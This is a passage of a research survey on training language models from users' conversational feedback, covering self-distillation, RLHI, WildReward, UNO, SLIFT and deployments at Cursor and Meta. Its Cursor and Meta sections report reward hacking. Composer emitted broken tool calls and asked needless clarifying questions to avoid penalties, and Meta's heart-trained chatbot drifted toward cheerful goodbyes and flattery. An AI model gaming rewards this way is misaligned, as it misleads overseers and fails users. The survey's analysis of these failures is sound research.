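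All of these methods need the serving probability, which public chat logs lack. Knowing it also helps little if the service always returns its most likely answer. In *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, Lawrence (2017) calls off-policy methods "theoretically questionable" for commercial translation services that work this way. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) nevertheless gained up to 2 BLEU points with simulated feedback. They adjusted the objective so that training couldn't succeed simply by making every logged translation more likely.

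For WildChat, Kleine Buening and colleagues considered estimating the missing probabilities by training a model to imitate the logged answers. This made no meaningful difference in preliminary experiments, so they left the error uncorrected. Other researchers have the model write new answers, or use the log only to train a reward model.

### Self-distillation from the user's next message

A model can often fix its answer after reading the user's complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability to train the model without rewards, through self-distillation. Distillation normally trains one model to match the probabilities of a better one. In self-distillation, the better model is the same model with extra information, in this case the user's next message.

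Each training example consists of the conversation so far (x), the answer (y) and the user's next message (o). The model first assigns a probability to each token of y given x. It then assigns probabilities to the same tokens again, with a note added to the prompt. The note presents o as a future user message and contains the instruction "use this to guide your answer". The model generates no new text in either pass, so the method needs no rewritten answer, label or reward model.

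The training signal for each token is the difference between the two log-probabilities, called the advantage:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

Training raises a token's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

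| Token | Probability before the complaint | Probability after the complaint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma because the answer should have stopped there. Once the model has written "YES, water", it will probably continue with "is wet" whether or not it has been shown the complaint, so those words receive little of it. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

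The full loss compares the probabilities of every token the model could have written at each position:

L(θ) = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The bar over the second π marks the version of the model that has read the complaint. This version stays fixed during each update, because otherwise the model could also lower the loss by learning to ignore complaints. If the model wrote the answer itself, updating it with the advantages has the same effect on average as minimising the loss.

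With a log from another model, that equivalence no longer holds. The model learns to continue GPT-4's half-finished answers, which may look unlike its own. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* bounds the resulting error in a closely related method. The update from logged answers differs from the on-policy update by at most 2G times the distance between the two collections of half-finished answers, where G is the largest gradient any of them can produce. The distance runs from 0 for identical collections to 1 for collections with nothing in common. The bound is therefore reassuring for a log from last week's version of the same model, but much less so for a 2023 log from another company's model.

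Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve users. Assume that people choose their next message according to how rewarding they find it, and that the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it reads the message. The expected log-ratio for a whole answer is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's hidden reward and Z is a normalising term. This isn't quite the same as maximising the reward, because Z also depends on the answer. The Bayesian assumption is also a poor fit for complaints. Somebody reasoning backwards from "I said YES or NO only" would conclude that the answer had probably been too long, whereas the training prompt asks the model to treat the message as advice. The case for the method thus rests mainly on the experiments.

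### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a subset of about 3% of WildChat's conversations, selected for signs of feedback. After dropping conversations with no second user message, Kleine Buening and colleagues had about 14,000 left, with around 50,000 user replies. They also trained on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

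| Test | Before training | Filtered log | Unfiltered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Filtering the log improved results on every test, while training on the unfiltered log slightly lowered the score for mathematics and coding. Two versions of another open model, Olmo3-7B, gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval when trained on the filtered log. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding.

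Imitating the answers in the same log worked much worse than self-distillation. It halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score and cut IFEval from 81.9 to 73.2, MMLU-Pro from 58.1 to 51.2 and creative writing from 8.0 to 2.6. This rules out the possibility that self-distillation works by copying GPT-4, but it doesn't prove that the gains came from what users wrote. A stricter check would be to shuffle the feedback so that each answer is paired with another user's reply, as Kreutzer's team did with eBay's ratings.

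Some indirect evidence comes from 24 conversations in which the researchers examined the advantages. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" had strongly negative advantages. When the user asked an unrelated question next (27 × 4), the advantages were close to zero. The method therefore seems to ignore many irrelevant messages without a separate filter, though a change of subject sometimes produced weak positive advantages, as if the user had approved of the answer.

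An outside test had the opposite result. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* includes a self-distillation baseline trained on 15,000 examples from WildFB, the rated version of WildChat. Qwen3-8B's scores fell from 44.5 to 41.8 on AlpacaEval, from 82.6 to 79.8 on IFEval and from 62.3 to 60.5 on MMLU-Pro. Mistral's Ministral3-14B also got worse on all three.

Several differences could explain the conflict. The outside test used other conversations and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. It was also run by researchers with a rival method, who had less reason to tune the baseline carefully. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored 49.3 on AlpacaEval in one paper and 44.5 in the other, a gap nearly twice the 2.6-point gain from self-distillation. That gain is promising but should be considered fragile until someone reproduces it independently.

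### Adapting to one simulated person

The most striking results for self-distillation are in personalisation, though they come from simulated users. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-8B play a user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries and commented briefly on each answer. They updated Qwen3-4B's weights as the comments arrived. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. The trained model did at least as well as an untrained one given a full description of the user's tastes.

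When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behavior. In a longer test, the user expressed three compatible preferences in turn, for 500 exchanges each, including a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question". Qwen3-8B kept following the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as both the user and the judge here because smaller models had been too unreliable.

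The method was designed for this situation, since the model learns from reactions to its own answers. The situation is also unusually easy, because the simulated user stayed on topic, commented on every answer and mentioned only the preference in question. The judge worked from the same description of the user and was told to ignore factual accuracy. With a real person, the model would have to infer preferences from much patchier remarks.

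*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) tries to make such remarks more useful by keeping a set of written guesses about the user. The model reads these guesses both with and without the next message. If one of the guesses is already that the bookkeeper's copy of Excel needs semicolons, the model can learn to act on that guess rather than to put semicolons in every user's formulas.

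### Rewriting answers with the user's history in view

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, from researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University, replaces the old answers. Its method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), keeps only the users' messages from WildChat. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model to be trained, writes new answers to fit the surrounding conversation. The answers now come from the model being trained, but the users' complaints are still about the original answers. If GPT-3.5 got the bookkeeper's comparison backwards and Llama didn't, the log will contain a correct formula followed by a complaint that it is wrong.

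RLHI also summarises each person's past conversations in a short profile, which might say that the user likes statistics or wants quick takeaways. One version of the method then has Llama rewrite answers in response to the user's feedback, and trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. It does so with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training maximises

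log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p) − log π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p) ] )

where p is the profile, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and β controls how strongly the preference counts. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression grows when the model makes the preferred answer more likely, or the rejected one less likely, than the frozen copy does.

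The other version can learn from requests that drew no feedback. Llama generates 64 answers to each request, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them using the user's profile as context. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the pair for DPO.

To test both versions, the researchers held out the last five conversations of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original. The useful baselines are models given similar training without the feedback or, for the second version, with a reward model that had no access to the profile.

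| Training | Win rate on held-out WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Answers ranked without the profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Answers ranked with the profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the training procedure rather than from what users said. User feedback added 5.7 points on the held-out conversations and 0.5 on AlpacaEval, while user profiles added 3.4 and 0.9. The gains on the held-out conversations, the test that concerns individual users, are worthwhile but much smaller than the improvement over the untrained model. Ten human judges preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback.

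Filtering was also essential. The researchers discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original answer, and other low-quality examples. The gain on held-out users was 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 without it. The method therefore relied heavily on an existing reward model to determine which complaints to trust. This may help explain why feedback-guided rewrites didn't do the harm that Liu's team observed on long requests. Liu's team trained models to imitate a stronger model's rewrites without such a filter.

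Training on conversations from 1,268 people also worked better than training on the same amount of data from 10 people. A single company's log would have a large advantage in user variety over data from a small group of paid donors.

RLHI also improved Llama's average score on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback for that experiment was artificial. The researchers found no public log of people discussing difficult reasoning problems, so they generated user comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" from 10,000 faulty mathematics solutions in which human annotators had marked the wrong step. An ordinary user who needs help with a problem may not know which step is wrong.

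### A reward model trained on reactions

Another way to avoid training directly on the old answers is to train a reward model on people's reactions to GPT-4, then use it to score new answers from the model being trained. This method doesn't require serving probabilities, but the off-policy problem remains because the scores may be unreliable for answers unlike any in the log.

Most user replies contain no clear verdict on the model's answer, which makes the logs hard to train on. *WildReward* reports that in a sample of 10,000 replies from WildChat, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers therefore counted engaged follow-up questions as mild approval. They also relabelled some neutral replies as positive if the user had expressed approval within two turns while discussing the same topic, which added about 12,000 examples. After discarding the remaining neutral replies,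 they had 186,000 answers rated from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction).

With no pairs of answers to compare, the reward model estimates the probability that a rating y exceeds each of the first three levels, and adds the results:

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer would score 2.6. The method preserves the order of the ratings without assuming that the step from rejection to correction is as large as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

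The 8-billion-parameter version outscored eight conventional reward models on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a more stylish wrong one. It scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight. The researchers suggest that real users are quick to complain about long, polished answers that are wrong. On RewardBench, a broader test, it scored 86.0%, below the best conventional model's 95.1%.

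A tiny number of misleading complaints had a large effect. People often object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, and the researchers found and fixed about 572 such cases. A smaller version of the reward model preferred the correct refusal in 90.4% of test cases with the fix, but only 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, where the reward model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, the fix lowered its accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%, a drop the researchers say little about.

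The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts from another source. This experiment is the clearest evidence that it matters which model wrote the answers. When Llama wrote four answers per prompt before training began, DPO raised its average score on six tests from 58.1 to 58.6. When the current version of Llama wrote eight new answers per prompt during training, the average rose to 62.6, though the larger number of answers may account for part of the difference. With new answers and a conventional reward model, ArmoRM, the average was 60.4.

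These results can't be used to rank the methods. The untrained Llama scored 33.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 in *WildReward* and 20.9 in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable.

### Deciding where a correction should apply

So far, the methods mostly use what they learn to update one set of weights. This works for corrections that apply to everyone, such as fixing the bookkeeper's backwards comparison, but not for the one about semicolons. Two methods from 2026 try to limit where each correction applies.

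*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* presents UNO, a method in which a model turns each complaint into short rules. For example, if a user asks for a news-style report on an academic paper and finds the result too technical, the rules might be to use accessible language and emphasise the technology's practical impact. The model rewrites its answer to follow the rules, and UNO groups conversations that have similar requests and rules.

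UNO next estimates which groups are reliable. A rule the model would not have produced itself may be valuable new knowledge or a user's mistake, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two. UNO has the model predict the rules from the request alone and measures how far the predictions are from the actual rules. If the average gap in a group is small, UNO uses DPO to train an adapter that answers such requests directly. It keeps the adapter only if an LLM judge prefers the adapter's answers to the original model's at least 53% of the time. If the gap is large or the adapter fails this test, UNO trains a critic instead. The critic predicts what a user would complain about, and the original model revises its draft accordingly. Requests unlike any in the log go to the original model.

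On the four groups of tasks in MemoryBench, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's scores by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Applying DPO to all the rewritten answers at once lowered two of the four scores, one by 4 points. With Microsoft's phi-4 as the starting model, DPO cut the score for tasks with long inputs and short outputs from 46.5 to 32.6, while UNO raised it to 52.6.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the checks after training. The researchers acknowledge that measuring the gap had no direct effect on final performance, because the judge would have caught the failed adapters anyway. It did avoid training adapters that would fail, which saved more than half the training in three of the four task groups. The sorting was also coarse, with only two to four clusters in each task group. Requests for Excel formulas belong in the same cluster even when users' copies of Excel need different separators, so UNO could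 still apply one person's preference to others.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* makes finer distinctions with a method called SLIFT, which splits each message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. A point is a "fix" if every valid answer would have to satisfy it, and a "spec" if it describes an optional refinement. Anything else, including unrelated requests and ambiguous remarks, is "null". In the bookkeeper's complaint, the direction of the comparison is a fix, and the semicolons are a spec because the request never mentioned them. In WildFB, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as specs and 38% as null. Another language model checked a sample of these labels and agreed with about five in six.

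SLIFT trains two adapters. The first learns the fixes by self-distillation, with an extra loss term that discourages drift from the original model. The second takes the request and the first adapter's answer as input, and either keeps the answer or suggests a refinement. It does not have the user's feedback at that point, so it can suggest semicolons only if something in the request or the answer points to them. This protects other users from the bookkeeper's preference, but the bookkeeper would have to mention the semicolons again next time.

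After training on 15,000 examples from WildFB, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 82.6 to 86.4 on IFEval and from 44.5 to 47.7 on AlpacaEval, while MMLU-Pro barely changed. Models trained with conventional DPO or to imitate rewritten answers scored slightly below the original model. When the researchers trained the first adapter on fixes and specs together, the AlpacaEval score was almost unchanged at 44.6, so keeping optional preferences out of the default behaviour was as important as learning the corrections. The second adapter also needed examples of when to leave an answer alone. Without them, it interfered so often that the IFEval score fell to 72.2.

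These results fit the finding by Don-Yehiya's team that only about half of complaints, if acted on, would improve the answer for everybody. They may also explain why simpler methods give conflicting results, since a log with more personal requests would do more damage to a model that learns from all of them. But the evidence comes from overlapping teams. Qingyao Ai and Yiqun Liu helped build MemoryBench and also worked on UNO and SLIFT, and nobody outside the group appears to have tested either method.

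### Fixed logs and live loops

"Online" has two meanings in this research. In *WildReward* and RLHI, it means that the current model keeps writing new answers for a reward model to score, without any new users. It can also mean a live loop, in which people react to the updated model and their reactions are used for the next update.

| Method | What it takes from the log | Test with a log of real conversations | Test with repeated rounds of new feedback |
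|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | the user's next message | yes | simulated users, up to 1,500 exchanges |
| RLHI | feedback and user profiles | yes | none |
| WildReward | ratings inferred from replies | yes | none |
| UNO | rules and rewritten answers | no, simulated log | simulated users, two rounds |
| SLIFT | separate points from each message | yes | simulated users, two rounds |

The two-round tests split MemoryBench's training tasks in half. Each method learned from the first half, answered the second half with its updated model, and learned again from a simulated user's reactions. SLIFT's average score with Qwen3-8B rose from 49.2 to 53.1 and then 54.9. Self-distillation, which had failed on the real log in the same paper, rose from 49.2 to 50.1 and then 50.6. UNO also improved on most tasks between rounds. Both papers show that a second round can bring further gains, but two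 rounds are too few to reveal the slow decline that Kongsilp observed over months of simulated nightly training.

None of the five methods has been tested in a loop where real people use each updated model and their conversations train the next one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* predicts "major gains" from letting a deployed model learn continually from its own conversations, but its experiments used a fixed dataset. Testing that prediction requires a service with enough users to react to each new version. Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, already have such services.

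## What do companies report about training on their own users' feedback?

Cursor and Meta have both trained models on their own users' reactions and then A/B tested the resulting models. Cursor can repeat this cycle several times a day. Meta's teams take longer per cycle, and two of them reached different conclusions about how directly a model should learn from what users click. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves.

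### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it, or ignores it and keeps typing. The model runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which happens more than 400 million times a day across all users, so Cursor collects a lot of behavioural feedback.

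Many of the suggestions were unwelcome. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, point out that the code often doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next, and that a wrong guess is distracting. They wanted the model to show nothing in those cases. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

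0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further edits elsewhere in the code.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a standard formula for raising a model's average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion and R is the reward. The average E must run over suggestions made by the model being trained, so the reactions already collected are off-policy after a single update. Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions instead of correcting for this, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours per step.

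The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer that they didn't want.

### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor then used a similar method for Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours.

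Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions is not. Training on live use removes the need to simulate either.

In each cycle, the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, and Cursor converts billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards. It then uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor checks the new version for unexpected regressions with automated tests, including its own CursorBench. If it finds no significant ones, it releases the new version to users and uses their reactions in the next cycle.

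The speed keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even then, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect off-policy training to be even harder, and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two gains are small. For example, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise the share of edits kept from 60% to 61.4%. Such gains could add up over many updates, but the post doesn't give the test's sample size, margin of error or length. Users may also have been happier partly because the agent was faster.

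Longer tasks could make the five-hour cycle harder to maintain. Composer now usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to spend more time working in the background, so feedback will be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. But if a task takes all day, several new versions may have replaced the one that started it before the user reacts, and the feedback would again be off-policy.

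### Broken commands and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first was to make invalid tool calls, which are the structured commands an agent uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so these examples never earned a negative reward.

Cursor's Composer learned to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples instead of penalizing them. Suppose success earned a reward of 1, failure earned −1, and Composer had a 30% chance of completing a task. Attempting the task would earn −0.4 on average, while a broken tool call would earn 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as negative.

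The second hack was harder to spot because it involved asking clarifying questions, which is often desirable. A programmer who asks for "better date handling" may well want to be asked which format to use. But part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, which contained no edit to penalise. The reward never made asking another question worse than attempting the edit, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward function, but it hasn't published the new formula.

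Both hacks show that it matters a lot which behaviors earn a reward of zero. Zero was the right reward when Tab showed nothing, because a programmer loses little without an autocomplete suggestion. But someone who asks an agent to change their code does lose something if the agent never tries.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users object when a model fails to do what they want. The clarifying questions support only the first claim, because the reward Cursor had built from users' behaviour was encouraging them, and Cursor caught them by watching the edit rate instead.

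### Other uses of programmers' reactions

GitHub's next edit suggestions compete directly with Tab, but GitHub uses customers' reactions mainly to choose between models rather than as a reward for training them. Its first model, trained on internal pull requests, performed worse than an ordinary LLM. Pull requests show finished changes but leave out the intermediate steps, the abandoned edits, and the moments when it would have been best to suggest nothing. The result is discouraging for outside researchers, because pull requests are among the easiest public records of programmers' work to find.

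GitHub then recorded editing sessions by internal volunteers and trained on them. Later it added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model grading the suggestions. GitHub uses customers' behaviour at the end, in A/B tests that measure how often they accept or hide a candidate model's suggestions. When developers complained that the model interrupted too often, GitHub also added more training examples in which the right response was no edit.

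GitHub's November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and its acceptance rate was 26.5% higher. These changes are close to Tab's, although GitHub's rewards came from a grading model. The companies started from different models, so the figures can't be used to tell which method is better. But GitHub's result shows that a company can make autocomplete more selective without using live reactions as a reward.

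Google has also judged a model by what programmers do with its code. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an A/B test between a standard Gemini model and one fine-tuned for software engineering. The fine-tuned model did better on code acceptance and on how much of its code survived. Some users liked it enough to look for ways around the experiment to get it back, which is a problem because the test depends on people using the version they were assigned.

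A company can use its logs in ordinary training as well as in a live loop. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. According to Cursor, the training data included trillions of tokens from its service, recording how developers work and interact with agents.

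SpaceX has also bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. That price covers the whole business, so it doesn't measure what the logs are worth. The product became Grok Build at the end of November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to react with a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's researchers chose hearts as their training signal partly because users who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and this correlation was stronger than for a thumbs-up. The correlation doesn't prove that earning more hearts would make more users return, since people who already like the chatbot may be more likely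 to do both.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. In these examples, 10% of the responses had a heart, far more than normal. Given one response with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But it treated every response without a heart as negative. If the bookkeeper's chatbot had used this system, the correct formula would probably have received no heart and counted the same as the faulty one.

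Even so, the reward model predicted well which versions of the chatbot would earn more hearts. The researchers had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with its results in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, which matters because a model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

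They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety had a weight of 0.3, both as judged by reward models trained on annotators' preferences.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
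| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This is one of the clearest tests of user feedback from any company, because the versions differed only in how much weight hearts received. The baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, and the other two earned about 1,100 and 1,280, so the gains were large relative to the baseline but small in absolute terms.

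The smaller gain is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The experiment assigned users rather than individual prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The 28% gain is much more certain.

The two versions trained on hearts received more of them, but their helpfulness scores fell by about 4% and 16%, and both broke safety rules slightly more often. The researchers found that the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it would have been of little use for improving spreadsheet formulas.

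The version with the highest weight on hearts also began to overuse goodbyes such as "bye, sending love!" People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, it repeatedly said goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish.

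The researchers saw this repetition only in the version with a weight of 0.3, and considered the 0.1 version free of visible reward hacking. But the lower weight only made the problem less obvious. The share of the 0.1 version's responses containing "bye" had also nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well for helpfulness, which would still allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation.

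### Fifteen generations of character chatbots

Another Meta team worked on chatbots that play characters created by users on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the underlying model, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. For each generation, the team selected conversations from recent use, collected new judgements from annotators, trained reward models on those judgements, updated the chatbot and ran a week-long A/B test.

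The goal was engagement, which the team measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly how regularly people used the chatbots during the week, and depth is roughly how much people wrote, averaged over those who wrote anything. Depth alone can mislead, because a model that drove away casual users would raise the average even if nobody wrote more.

The table shows the results for the eight models released after the launch, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last two columns show how often a reward model rated the new version's answers above the previous version's, on prompts from the public and from internal testers.

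| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Preferred on public prompts | Preferred on internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% (−1.7 to 1.0) | +3.5% (−0.8 to 8.0) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% (0.7 to 2.8) | +1.4% (−3.0 to 6.0) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% (0.9 to 3.3) | +3.8% (0.4 to 7.3) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% (3.5 to 5.5) | +18.2% (15.8 to 20.7) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
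| V12 | +0.1% (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9% (−5.6 to −0.2) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.7) | +19.4% (17.2 to 21.7) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% (6.5 to 11.2) | +11.2% (7.4 to 15.2) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% (−0.1 to 0.9) | +5.0% (4.0 to 6.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Of the eight models, six improved both measures of engagement, and four had statistically significant gains on both. Nie and colleagues report that seven improved engagement, which is true of each measure taken separately. Some of the gains did not come from feedback. V9 introduced image generation, which on its own raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, about as much as V9's entire gain. The team attributes V10's improvement mainly to the chatbot beginning to offer images without being asked.

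V12 was trained too hard against a reward model. It had the highest score on public prompts of any version, but people wrote less. The team concluded that V12 had exploited errors in the reward model, and advised keeping this score below 65%. The table doesn't fit that rule very well, since V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% and were among the most successful versions. V12's sharp drop on internal prompts looks like a better warning sign, but one failure is too little evidence to set a reliable threshold.

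Annotators' preferences provided the main reward throughout. The team also trained models to predict five user reactions: continuing the conversation within ten minutes, giving a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down, and sending written feedback. Only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up were reliable enough to keep, and the team used them to help choose training examples. The chatbot wrote several answers to a prompt, reward models ranked them, and the best answer became an example to imitate if it scored highly enough.

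The team decided against using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that made it possible, so the prediction favours long answers over questions.
- People tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is exchanging pleasantries. This rewards flattery, which OpenAI also encountered in GPT-4o.
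- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. The prediction model can learn to recognise the activity instead of judging the answer.
- A user who was already pleased by earlier messages may react well to a poor one.

The first problem is the reverse of what happened at Cursor, where the reward led to too many clarifying questions. The second is much like the goodbyes in Meta's general chatbot. Nie and colleagues conclude that "effectively leveraging user signals for RL training remains an open research question". Their colleagues' experiment with hearts is consistent with this, since it raised the number of hearts but made the answers less helpful by Meta's own measure.

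The report also contains some of the best evidence that recent logs are more valuable than old ones. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotators' judgements up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in October's live annotation chats only 50.3% of the time, no better than guessing. A public log that is two years old may therefore be a poor guide to what people want from a current chatbot, at least for social conversation.

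A chatbot can also pick up bad habits from old conversations. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The chatbot's average emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now cleans up the training conversations as well as correcting the reward.

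### Clicks on advertisements

Meta has also trained a model on reactions from people who never used it. Its advertising software can suggest new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model for this, AdLlama, on a large record of how often Facebook users had clicked on past ads. Advertisers are the ones using the software, so this isn't quite training on its own users' feedback.

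Advertisers had long been testing several texts with the same picture and audience. This gave the researchers pairs of ads that differed only in their wording, each with a click rate based on many people. Most chat logs have no such pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs was better at ranking similar texts than one trained to predict the click rate of each ad separately. The team then trained AdLlama to maximise

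r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

where r is the predicted appeal of text y for an advertiser's original x. The second term penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and the third for writing at length, which it otherwise tended to do.

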